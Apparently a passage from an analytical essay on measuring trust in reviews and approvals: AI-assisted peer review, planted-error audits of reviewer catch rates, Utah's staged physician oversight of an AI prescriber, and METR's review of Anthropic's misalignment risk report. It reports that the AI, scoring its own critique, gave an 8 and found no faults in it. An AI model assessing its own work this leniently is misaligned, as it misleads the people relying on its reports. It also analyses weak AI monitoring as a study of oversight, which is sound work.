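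Under the proposal, reviewers would write critiques but would not turn them into scores or recommendations. A second evaluator would check whether the evidence supports each critique, whether the reviewer interpreted the paper correctly, and whether the fault is serious enough to affect the decision. Authors could challenge a judgement and get it changed. The record would show any poorly supported judgement that had swayed a decision.

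Wang and colleagues tried one version on a single paper, which the ICLR conference had rejected in 2025 with scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four newly recruited people scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 based on that critique. The AI also read the four original human critiques and inferred that they justified scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8, including a 6 for the critique whose reviewer had given a 3. It flagged possible faults in all four critiques. An experienced area chair then read the results and rejected the paper, as the conference had.

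A trial this small can show that people can follow the procedure, but little else. Nobody established whether the AI's flags were right, so the catch rate is unknown. All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review, but two never opened the paper, and someone who reads only the critique can't tell whether it misdescribes the work. The supervisors gave similar scores, but these may not reflect four independent judgments because they all relied on the same text.

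Adding a human supervisor to each human review always means more work. But Wang and colleagues calculate that replacing some full reviews with supervision of an AI critique would save reviewers time, if supervising takes less time than reviewing. The area chair found the job neither easier nor harder.

Another result, from a single case, supports separating the roles. When the AI scored its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and found no faults in what it had written.

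### Planted errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the work they check. Airports have done this for years with baggage screeners. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it. The software then displays a message that the image was a test and records whether she caught it. The airport can work out her catch rate from these tests without knowing how many real weapons she missed.

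To test the review of written reports, an auditor would take reports already verified against their sources and insert one error into each, such as a lapsed certificate or a citation that doesn't support its claim. Reviewers would then receive the altered reports among their normal work. They should also receive some verified reports without inserted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The auditor also has to keep every planted error out of the version that people use.

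Suppose reviewers catch 21 of 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 35% with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 48%. Suppose also that 80% of reports are correct and that reviewers approve 97% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 reports, they would approve 776 correct ones and 130 wrong ones. An approved report would then have about an 86% chance of being correct (84% to 88% across the interval), compared with 80% for all reports. A reader who assumed a catch rate of 90% would put that chance at 97%. Even a small audit can therefore correct a large overestimate of the catch rate, although narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 350 planted errors.

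The same audit gives a rough count of the genuine errors that remain. If the reviewers also found 14 genuine errors, and they catch genuine errors at the same 35% rate, there were about 40 to begin with and about 26 are still there. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many bugs are left in a program.

Both calculations assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Some of the errors that Biswas and colleagues planted in conference papers were too minor for a reviewer to mention. Planted errors can also be too easy to find, especially if reviewers learn the auditor's habits.

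People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An audit that plants an error in every fifth report could therefore greatly overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day. Spreading 60 errors over 3,000 reports would give a fairer result but would take much longer.

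Managers might also use the scores to punish individual reviewers, who would then look for planted errors instead of real ones. A trial is still needed to test whether regular audits make document reviewers more careful. For now, the reason to plant errors is to measure how many of them reviewers catch.

### When approval can be relaxed

Approving every output is expensive, so an organisation will want to stop at some point. Utah is trying a schedule for reducing review. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the state lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions after they are made, and after that they check a weekly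 sample.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below about 3%, because at that rate 100 correct prescriptions in a row would happen only about one time in 20. But this assumes that she catches every error. If she catches half, the limit rises to nearly 6%, and if she catches 35%, it rises above 8%.

A clean record for the first 100 patients could come from good prescribing by the AI or lenient review by the physician. Planting some wrong prescriptions among the real ones would help show which, as long as a safeguard kept the planted ones from reaching patients. Asking the physician to choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice would also help.

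Whether an error rate of 3% or 6% is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to reverse. That makes the schedule easier to defend than it would be for blood thinners. Moving to review afterwards is still a significant change, because from the 101st patient an error can reach someone before a physician sees it.

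Weekly sampling can be slow to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose a software update raised the error rate to 5%, and a physician who catches half of all errors checked 20 prescriptions a week. She would have about a 40% chance of finding an error each week, so the problem could easily go unnoticed for two weeks. It would be sensible for physicians to approve every prescription again for a while after each major update, since the first 100 patients tested a different version.

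### Agreement with a conclusion but not its argument

A reviewer may think that a claim is probably true but that the argument for it is weak. An approval form with only "approve" and "reject" boxes can't record this opinion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, expressed it clearly in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). The review examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low.

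METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

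How long the approval lasts depends on the reasons for it. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, a stronger model with the same safeguards might also be safe. If it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the conclusion may fail with the next release. Someone who heard only that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic would miss this distinction. METR also said it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

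### What an approval notice should state

A reader who learns only that a report "passed review" has to guess almost all the facts that determine how far to trust the approval. A short notice could provide them. The table lists what a notice might include about the supplier report, with invented figures, and shows whether the experiments with readers have tested the effect of including it.

| Item | Example | Tested on readers? |
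|---|---|---|
| What was checked | Structure and prices; nobody checked the safety certificate | No |
| By whom | A language model, then a purchasing manager | Partly |
| Independence | The manager saw the model's review first, and both used only the supplier's documents | No |
| Catch rate | 21 of 60 planted errors caught; 3% of correct reports rejected | No |
| Resubmissions | Approved on the third submission | No |

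The experiments on source labels by Reis and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues are a partial test, but neither team tested a notice that named the reviewer of a finished output.

The list of what was checked is probably the easiest item to provide and the most useful for judging a particular claim. A manager who reads that nobody checked the certificate knows what to look up. The catch rate is harder to understand, and some readers may take "35%" to mean that 35% of the report is wrong. It may be clearer to give the calculated result, that about 86% of approved reports are correct.

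An approval can mean something very different depending on how many times the report was submitted. A report that passes the strict reviewer from the theory of approvals on the first try has a 92% chance of being correct. If the same report fails twice and then passes unchanged on the third try, the chance is about 4%, assuming each verdict is independent. A report that the producer corrected between submissions could have a much higher chance of being correct, so the notice should also state what changed.

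Full disclosure could backfire in two ways. A producer who has to reveal rejections may choose an easier reviewer from the start, as in the model of certifiers by Farhi and colleagues. A detailed notice may impress readers by its length and lead them to trust a report more, even if the notice says that the reviewer misses most errors. An experiment with a "verified" label could also test this second effect by showing some readers the full notice instead.
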